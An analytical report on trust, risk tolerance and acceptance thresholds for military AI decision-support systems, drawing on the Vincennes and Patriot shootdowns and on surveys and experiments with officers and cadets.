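# Trust and Risk Tolerance in Military Use of Machine-Learning Decision Systems

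## Who decides whether a military AI system is reliable enough

A decision-support system is software that recommends something, such as a target or a plan, for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces now build many such systems with machine learning. Engineers give a program large numbers of labelled examples rather than handwritten rules, and the program finds patterns in the examples and applies them to new material. This suits tasks such as reading photographs, where nobody could write the rules down, but it also makes it hard to find out why the system made a given recommendation. Soldiers use these systems to find and rank targets and to propose plans, and the systems make errors. The people who fight with them, test them and pay for them often disagree about how much error is acceptable, and much of that disagreement has little to do with the software.

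Suppose software marks a vehicle in a drone photograph of a road as a missile launcher. An analyst compares the photograph with older images of the same road and passes the mark on. A commander considers what is near the vehicle and what a launcher could do in the next hour, then approves a strike. If the vehicle is a fuel lorry, the software made the first mistake, but the analyst and the commander each had a chance to catch it. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes the same hazard: a model mislabels an object because nothing like it appeared in training, and the label then feeds a targeting decision. According to the study, models in use are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, a difference engineers call distribution shift.

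### The basic terms

Reliability means how consistently a system performs as intended under stated conditions. Evidence that a launcher detector works over desert in clear weather does not establish that it works over forest in fog. Reliability also depends on what the system is intended to do. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system might very consistently find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them while taking no account of civilians nearby.

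Trust is the decision to use a system because one expects it to perform reliably. Psychologists often use the word for a state of mind instead. In their much-cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour. They separate the two because an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. An overworked analyst may also rely on software he doubts.

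Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the machine's capability. The two match along the diagonal, while points above it show overtrust and points below it show distrust. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely trust follows changes in capability. Even if an analyst's trust in the launcher detector is about right on average, it has poor resolution if he trusts the detector as much at dusk as at noon, when it makes a third as many errors.

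Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong and the person could have checked it. In the example, the analyst has a second photograph that shows a fuel hose, but passes the mark on anyway. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes the underlying habit as favouring information from automated systems over information from other sources. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Lee and See's nearest example is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

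Better software does not necessarily cure automation bias. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching for rare errors. A system that fails one time in ten keeps its users alert. However, a detector that errs once in ten thousand marks, with nobody checking, still does less damage than one that errs once in ten, unless the checkers catch 999 of every thousand errors. Even so, a tester cannot judge the software alone and assume that analysts will be equally careful whatever its error rate.

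No one should simply try to raise trust in a system. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a paper for people who test military systems, observes that vendors have an interest in maximum trust, but testers should aim for trust that matches how reliable the system is.

### Commanders, testers and policymakers

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US federally funded research centre, objects to the common phrase "building in trust" because different people need different things before they will allow a system to be used in war. A commander needs assurance that the system will do its job, an operator needs to know when to rely on it, and Congress needs a reason to fund it. Tate considers a system ready when the authority in charge has enough justified confidence to permit its use in a particular setting. How much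 is enough depends on the risks and benefits as that authority sees them.

Commanders answer for the mission and for their troops. If a commander approves a strike that hits a fuel lorry and kills its driver, an investigation will start with that commander. If the commander holds fire and the vehicle is a launcher that fires on their own soldiers an hour later, they have to explain why nobody acted on the warning. Blame for waiting comes quickly and from the commander's own side, while blame for a wrong strike may come months later, from abroad, or never. The US Army has recently left more decisions about risk to units. According to *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, the Army's test command has removed restrictive language from its safety documents and now assesses each hazard both with and without precautions, which gives unit commanders options for managing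 the risk.

Testers are responsible for the evidence that a system works. The senior tester in the United States is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. Operational testing is done by realistic users in realistic conditions, unlike a developer's own tests. According to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), the law requires the director to give an opinion before a major weapons programme may go beyond low-rate production. That opinion must cover whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. For machine learning, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to evaluate also whether users can predict what a system will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual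 excludes generative AI, which can write text and draft plans, until test procedures for it mature.

Testers are blamed for delay. Weapons programmes frequently cite problems discovered in testing as a reason they cannot deliver faster, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An earlier GAO report, quoted by the National Research Council, described developers as frustrated by "what they perceive as overzealous testers". The complaint is a little odd, since testing reveals flaws rather than causing them. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee defended testing on the grounds that fixing problems early lowers the risk of discovering them in the field or, worse, in combat. But a missed deadline is obvious immediately, whereas the flaws in a bad system that testers let through appear later, when someone else is using it.

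Much of the pressure comes from programme managers, who run a system's development. According to a National Research Council panel, which admitted it was exaggerating slightly, these managers win promotion by taking a programme to its next milestone, so they tend to see deficiencies as things to fix later. Their representatives also sit with testers and evaluators in "scoring conferences", where six to eight people decide whether a possible failure during a test counts as one.

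Policymakers answer for budgets, law and the country's position among its rivals. The National Research Council wrote that the public will hold Congress and the Pentagon's leaders responsible if a flawed programme keeps its funding. They can also be blamed for letting the country fall behind. MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication, reported that Navy and Marine Corps officials at a conference in early 2026 were trying to balance speed and safety under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to make the department an "AI-first" force. Congress has legislated for both speed and safety. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption and others requiring standards and a common framework for assessing AI models.

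Each of these people relies on the others, so one person's confidence can become another's without anyone adding evidence. Christianson and colleagues describe this happening with the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing trusted the aircraft's new flight-control software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, the regulator trusted Boeing's certification, and two airliners crashed. The software was not machine learning, but an analyst who assumes that the testers checked a system is in much the same position, as is a commander who assumes that the analyst checked it.

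### The acceptance threshold

A small piece of decision theory shows how these people can disagree without any of them being unreasonable. Suppose a recommendation has probability p of being right. Let B be the gain from acting on a right recommendation, C the loss from acting on a wrong one, and W the cost of waiting, all on the same scale. Acting then brings an expected pB − (1 − p)C, and waiting brings −W. Acting is worthwhile when

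pB − (1 − p)C ≥ −W,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ (C − W)/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which a recommendation is worth acting on. It quantifies risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of error that a person or office will accept for an expected benefit.

Doctors know this reasoning well. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which finds the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. When waiting does no harm, the formula above reduces to C/(B + C), the same threshold that *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives for treating a patient who may be ill. The ratio of B to C can also be worked out from the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains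 that a doctor who treats at a 5 per cent chance of disease implies that leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating without need. By the same logic, a commander who insists on a threshold of 0.9 when there is no hurry is treating a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a right strike is good.

With B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if waiting does no harm and 0.5 if W = 4. Time pressure has nearly halved the required confidence, although the system is the same. At W = 9 the threshold reaches zero, and acting on any recommendation, however poor, is better than waiting. Time pressure has less effect when errors are more harmful. With C = 99, the same W of 4 lowers the threshold only from 0.99 to 0.95.

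The formula sets the threshold slightly too low because it counts a loss from waiting even when the vehicle is not a launcher. Letting a fuel lorry drive off does no harm. If waiting carries a loss of 4 only when the launcher is real, the threshold becomes C/(B + C + W), which is 9/14, or about 0.64. That is still far below 0.9, but a commander who treats every minute of waiting as a loss and acts at 0.5 is acting too readily. Commanders also have some control over W. For example, keeping the vehicle in view with a second drone reduces the loss from waiting and raises the threshold.

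### One test report, different decisions

Suppose a test report gives the launcher detector a p of 0.8, meaning that eight of every ten vehicles it marks as launchers are launchers. The Pentagon's manual calls this measure precision. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, but a detector can have high accuracy and low precision. For example, if 50 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a detector that finds 45 of them and wrongly marks 45 other vehicles has classified 950 vehicles correctly. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, but only half of the vehicles it marked are launchers, so p is 0.5.

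With p at 0.8, the decision depends on who reads the report. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Reader | B | C | W | Threshold | Is 0.8 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander whose troops are under fire | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Tester with no deadline | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | No |
| Policymaker worried about a rival | 1 | 19 | 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The same policymaker after a publicised wrong strike | 1 | 39 | 4 | 0.875 | No |

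The commander approves a strike, the tester signs an assessment, and the policymaker releases money or permission, but all three must judge whether 0.8 is reliable enough. The commander and the tester give opposite answers even though they agree entirely about how bad a wrong strike is. The policymaker switches from one answer to the other without any new tests. Hurrying the testers amounts to raising their W, so that they begin to count delay as a loss of their own.

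Something like this happens in practice, though people rarely use explicit numbers. In *How much testing is enough?*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, an Army project manager recalls that senior leaders gave field tests more credit than simulations based on photographs, and demanded more field tests each time the programme came up for a decision. The manager thought the extra tests were unnecessary and the leaders were risk-averse. This is one side's account, and the leaders may have had a higher C or doubted that the simulations measured the right p.

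### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not specify whose loss C measures. The driver of the fuel lorry has no part in the decision, and a commander who counts only the harm to his own side from a wrong strike might set C at 3 instead of 9. With no time pressure, that lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. The formula also assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh any harm, which is not true throughout the law of war. As Wood notes, the principle of proportionality will often require a force to hold its fire even when its weapons are fully capable of destroying the target, and a higher p does not remove that requirement.

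The formula also requires a known value of p, which can be hard to establish. Tate compares machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry. Testing is also expensive. The National Research Council calculated that estimating a missile's 80 per cent success rate to within five percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence, would require firing about 148 missiles out of a planned purchase of 1,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical scores may not match performance in the field. Laboratory results with people in the loop may not match it either. Tate cites medical-imaging software that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection in clinics. If the evidence allows any value of p between 0.6 and 0.95, a commander may plan on the middle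 of that range and a tester on the bottom, and they will disagree even if they use the same B, C and W.

For some recommendations, it is doubtful that anyone could measure p. An analyst can in principle go back and find out whether the vehicle was a launcher. Pfaff argues that a proposed plan is harder to judge by its outcome, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a spurious pattern may succeed. Without an agreed way to mark such advice right or wrong, there is no success rate to compare with a threshold.

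Finally, the formula deals with one decision at a time, but armies may use the same software thousands of times. At a threshold of exactly 0.9, with B = 1 and C = 9, a single strike breaks even on average. A thousand such strikes also break even, with about a hundred of them wrong. But a hundred wrong strikes may do more than a hundred times the harm of one, for example by ending an alliance, so weighing them is a political question as well as an arithmetical one. The errors may also be systematic. If the detector mistakes one local make of lorry for a launcher, it will do so wherever that lorry is driven, repeatedly endangering the same drivers. The National Academies' committee expected the problem to grow as forces link AI systems together, which may create cumulative risks that nobody anticipated when each system passed its own test.

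## Errors with automated air defence: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, two air-defence systems of the 1980s, used rules that engineers wrote by hand, not machine learning. But official inquiries into their worst errors compared recorded data with the crews' testimony, and so provide unusually detailed evidence of how people rely on automation in combat.

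### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team used the ship's data tapes to establish what its Aegis combat system had recorded.

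The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. The airliner came from Bandar Abbas, which served both civil and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The airliner also left 27 minutes late, which probably made it harder for the sailor who checked the airline timetable to identify the flight.

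| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports an F-14 to its superiors; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
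| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Sailors report a descent; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

The F-14 report came from a misused instrument. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis recorded the same Mode III code from the airliner throughout the flight. But on a separate indicator, the identification supervisor briefly saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. This indicator picked up replies from a fixed range until its operator changed the setting, and the supervisor had left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the code could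 have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The report of a descent is harder to explain. As the aircraft came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began calling out that it was losing altitude, although his own console showed a steady climb. Fogarty thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical officers suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Captain Will Rogers relied on his air-warfare officer, who relied on the petty officer. The air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude.

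The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight, and its captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft closing on his ship in the same way as an F-14. In effect, Crowe was arguing that the danger of waiting had so lowered the threshold for accepting that the aircraft was hostile that better information would hardly have affected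 the decision. But Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 nautical miles, because he had no electronic sign of a fighter, and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft is not hostile.

### Did the crew reject the machine?

Within weeks of the shootdown, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, citing leaks, that the Vincennes crew had misread accurate radar data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and cite the case as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

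The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry does not support that description. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Crew members entered both labels, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then F-14. Aegis correctly reported the aircraft's code, course, speed and altitude. Together these suggested an airliner but did not prove it, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed airline routes. Fogarty wrote only that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

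The crew neglected correct data, but Aegis had made no recommendation for them to overrule. The F-14 label began when the supervisor trusted an instrument too much and attached a stray code to the wrong aircraft.

In Washington, Crowe at first repeated the crew's mistakes, announcing that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor. The inquiry found both claims wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF indicator that would follow the selected aircraft. The defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and none of these measures was aimed at making crews trust the computer more.

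### How Patriot chooses its targets

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army fielded in 1984 and later adapted to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path, other characteristics and any reply to an IFF query. The crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen and should weigh it against whatever else they know. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

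*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard because risk tolerance would have been very high in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many more objects that its computer can misclassify, so the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode.

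That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control every step of an engagement and crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. The Army still came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 warning against this course, by his own account without success. He also recalls a member of the Army's later investigating team telling him that he had predicted in the paper everything that happened in 2003.

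### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so in self-defence, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

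Several safeguards had failed by then. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered queries in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

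The board also blamed training. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised against generic threats rather than learning to spot false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

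Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Pilots were also worried about Patriot. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a carrier-based F/A-18 pilot, named American Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed White near Karbala. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found White's jet instead.

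Accounts differ on how far the soldiers were at fault. US Central Command's investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary gave no more detail, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley attributes to hindsight. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without details of the alleged violations.

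### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

Patriot still did its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot engaged 11 targets and had classified nine of them correctly, a precision of 82 per cent.

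Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. This error rate was low per flight, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 90 such missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have left precision at about 98 per cent. Patriot was also densely deployed, with around 60 units, many of them able to detect the same aircraft. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

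The 82 per cent figure also averages over two quite different labels. Of the 11 targets, Patriot labelled only the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. Success against ballistic missiles gave crews no reason to trust the anti-radiation label.

The Defense Science Board named three main shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with nine missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training.

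### What the new rules cost

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery needed permission for each engagement, although a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". It made pilots safer from friendly fire but removed much of the defence of the troops and bases that Patriot protected. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the weaker defence was never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

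Within two weeks, crews went from trusting Patriot's labels to being forbidden to act on them, although its software had changed little. The new rule was crude because it applied equally to ballistic missiles, which Patriot had usually classified correctly, and to anti-radiation missiles, where its only classification had been wrong. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have addressed the Tornado error while weakening missile defence less, but would not have prevented the false ballistic missile track.

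The Army later accepted that Patriot was not always right and taught crews how to question its classifications, but it did not make training much longer. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He is less hopeful than the Defense Science Board about human oversight, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. But he also warns that operators who insist on approving every shot may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of missiles.

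### Too little trust and too much

Too much trust in the machine explains the Patriot errors better than too little trust explains the Vincennes error, but the excess trust lay more with the Army as an institution than with the crews. Commanders and trainers had years to examine Patriot's automatic mode and chose to rely on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from the think tank CSET that compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, also places much of the cause in doctrine, training and certification.

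The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a doubtful example of automation bias, which requires that the person could have checked the machine's advice. The crew had sent an IFF query and received no answer, and they had no wider air picture to consult. Their remaining check was to wait while an apparent missile came straight at them. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had introduced the standby rule because they no longer fully trusted Patriot, and the tactical director did not intend to fire. He either did not know or did not remember what his order would do in automatic mode, so the extra human step gave no protection.

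Aboard the Vincennes, the misplaced trust was mostly in other people. More operator control, the Defense Science Board's remedy for Patriot, would not have helped, because sailors had already chosen the aircraft's label and called out its altitude, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. The air-warfare officer could have checked the altitude by glancing at his own console, but he had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

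## Experiments on how officers trust AI advice

The inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns reconstructed decisions that crews had made under conditions nobody can repeat. Experimenters can change one detail and repeat the test. They have asked senior officers to rate hypothetical AI systems and have deliberately given cadets wrong advice, and the US Air Force has compared its battle planners with software. Nobody taking part was in danger, so the results describe how people trust machines in safe conditions.

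### What senior officers want from an AI system

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose future generals and admirals from these students. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and warns that they are not a representative sample of the US military as a whole.

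In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint survey, in which people judge whole descriptions rather than single features. Asking such officers directly whether they care about civilian casualties would reveal little, since they know what they are supposed to say. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equal opponent. A program filled in nine attributes at random: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians killed, the soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation in force and another country that had adopted the technology. Each officer read nine of these descriptions and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5 after each one. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

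Because the program set each attribute independently, descriptions with maximum precision had, on average, the same mix of the other attributes as descriptions with moderate precision. Any difference between their average ratings must come from precision or chance. Officers rated descriptions with maximum precision 0.70 on average and those with moderate precision 0.59, so the effect of precision was 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale. Lushenko describes such effects as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings, so it is safer to read the effects as changes in average ratings.

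| Attribute | Change from the baseline | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |
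| Other adopters | From Saudi Arabia to other countries, including China and Russia | Not significant |
| Platform | From air to ground or space | Not significant |

Civilian casualties mattered far more than any other factor. The highest level lowered the average rating by 0.31, to 0.47, just below neutral. If the effects add up, maximum precision and international regulation together would restore only 0.20 of that loss. But the effects do not always add up. For example, officers particularly disliked full autonomy in strikes, a combination that lowered trust by 0.12.

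The casualty figure of 0.31 should also be read with caution because officers read what the system had done as well as its characteristics, so they judged it with hindsight. A commander deciding whether to act on a recommendation knows at best how often the system is right, and learns who died only afterwards. The figure is therefore closer to a policymaker's reaction after a publicised wrong strike than to a commander's acceptance threshold before acting.

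Some officers explained their ratings with something close to such a threshold. One wanted precision "above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. If waiting does no harm, a threshold of 0.95 means treating a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a right strike is good. The officer's wording also conflates precision with accuracy, and the two can differ widely when real targets are rare. Another officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers, but would not field one that killed a thousand or more civilians to save at most two soldiers.

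Officers preferred shared control, rating such systems 0.68 on average, above both fully autonomous systems and those that a person operated entirely by hand. Lushenko emphasises international oversight, but officers rated it almost the same as US regulation, at 0.67 against 0.66. The survey is much stronger evidence that officers prefer some oversight to none than that they prefer international rules to domestic ones.

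Adoption by a rival made no significant difference to officers' trust, even though virtually every officer identified China and Russia as adversaries. A few said they felt less confident in a technology that China also had, because China might have developed ways to counter it. This result doesn't show whether competition makes governments field systems sooner. An officer may believe that China's adoption of a targeting system makes waiting more harmful without thinking the system any more reliable. In the threshold formula, rivalry would then raise W without changing p.

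Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but his scenario describes Army forces using a technology in battle. His article for the Modern War Institute also presents the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and he invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. That would be worth doing, because an officer can imagine a drone with 95 per cent precision more easily than advice on ending a war that is right 95 per cent of the time.

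### Adopting a system without trusting it

Officers may also approve systems they do not trust, but the evidence for this comes from comments rather than measurements, because Lushenko's survey asked about trust and not approval. One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but had to balance this against AI's large part in the military's future. Lushenko notes that orders from above may leave officers no choice about adopting AI, though senior officers have some say in how to develop it and train people to use it. He also suggests that some trust may be feigned, because subordinates copy their leaders' attitude.

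Trust is hard to infer from use. A commander may accept a targeting system because it seems likely to work, or because refusing it could bring trouble from superiors. A commander who accepts it to avoid trouble has a reason to check its recommendations carefully, but also a reason not to report too many faults. Counting the units that have adopted the system would not distinguish between these two kinds of commander.

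Younger people seem more willing to trust AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities across the United States. The cadets trusted AI systems more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate ones, especially when a system contributed a lot to the mission. Under the threshold formula, the required accuracy falls as the benefit rises, so accepting less accurate systems is not necessarily naive. It could still be a mistake if the cadets overestimated the benefit or thought too little about the people a less accurate system would hit.

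Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) studied senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, these officers judged AI by largely the same factors as the Americans, whether they were considering tactics, campaigns or strategy. His summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not establish that British officers would trade precision against civilian casualties at the same rate as the Americans. Lushenko regards the influence of national culture on military trust as an open question, which matters in practice for allies who may have to act on advice from each other's software.

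### Giving cadets wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues tested behaviour rather than opinions, using a task like the one the Vincennes crew faced. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. The correct answer depended on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.

The cadets had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with limits of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, but these descriptions were only labels. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, and they gave no advice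 in one round out of nine on average.

The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier run of the same experiment. Horowitz and Kahn had tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because they include trials in which the AI was right. A separate analysis of wrong advice alone, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, found rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

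### What the 44 per cent figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The trial counts suggest a different explanation, but if cadets really did reject nearly half of the AI's useful corrections, armies would have as much reason to worry about too little trust as about too much.

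The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, for a total of 1,180. Four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it, close to the 516 trials used for the reported percentages. The same calculation gives 1,560 expected trials for the 702 civilians, close to the 1,592 reported.

Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But there were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would contradict the first answer in about half of all trials, however skilled the participant was. Selecting only those trials would have left about 262 cadet trials. The 516 cadet trials therefore almost certainly include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

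About half of the 516 trials, or 258, would have involved correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as cases of aversion. Cadets could have rejected correct advice in all 229 only if their first answers were wrong in at least 89 per cent of the 258 trials, but their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time. Most of the 229 must therefore be trials in which a cadet answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and sensibly kept the answer.

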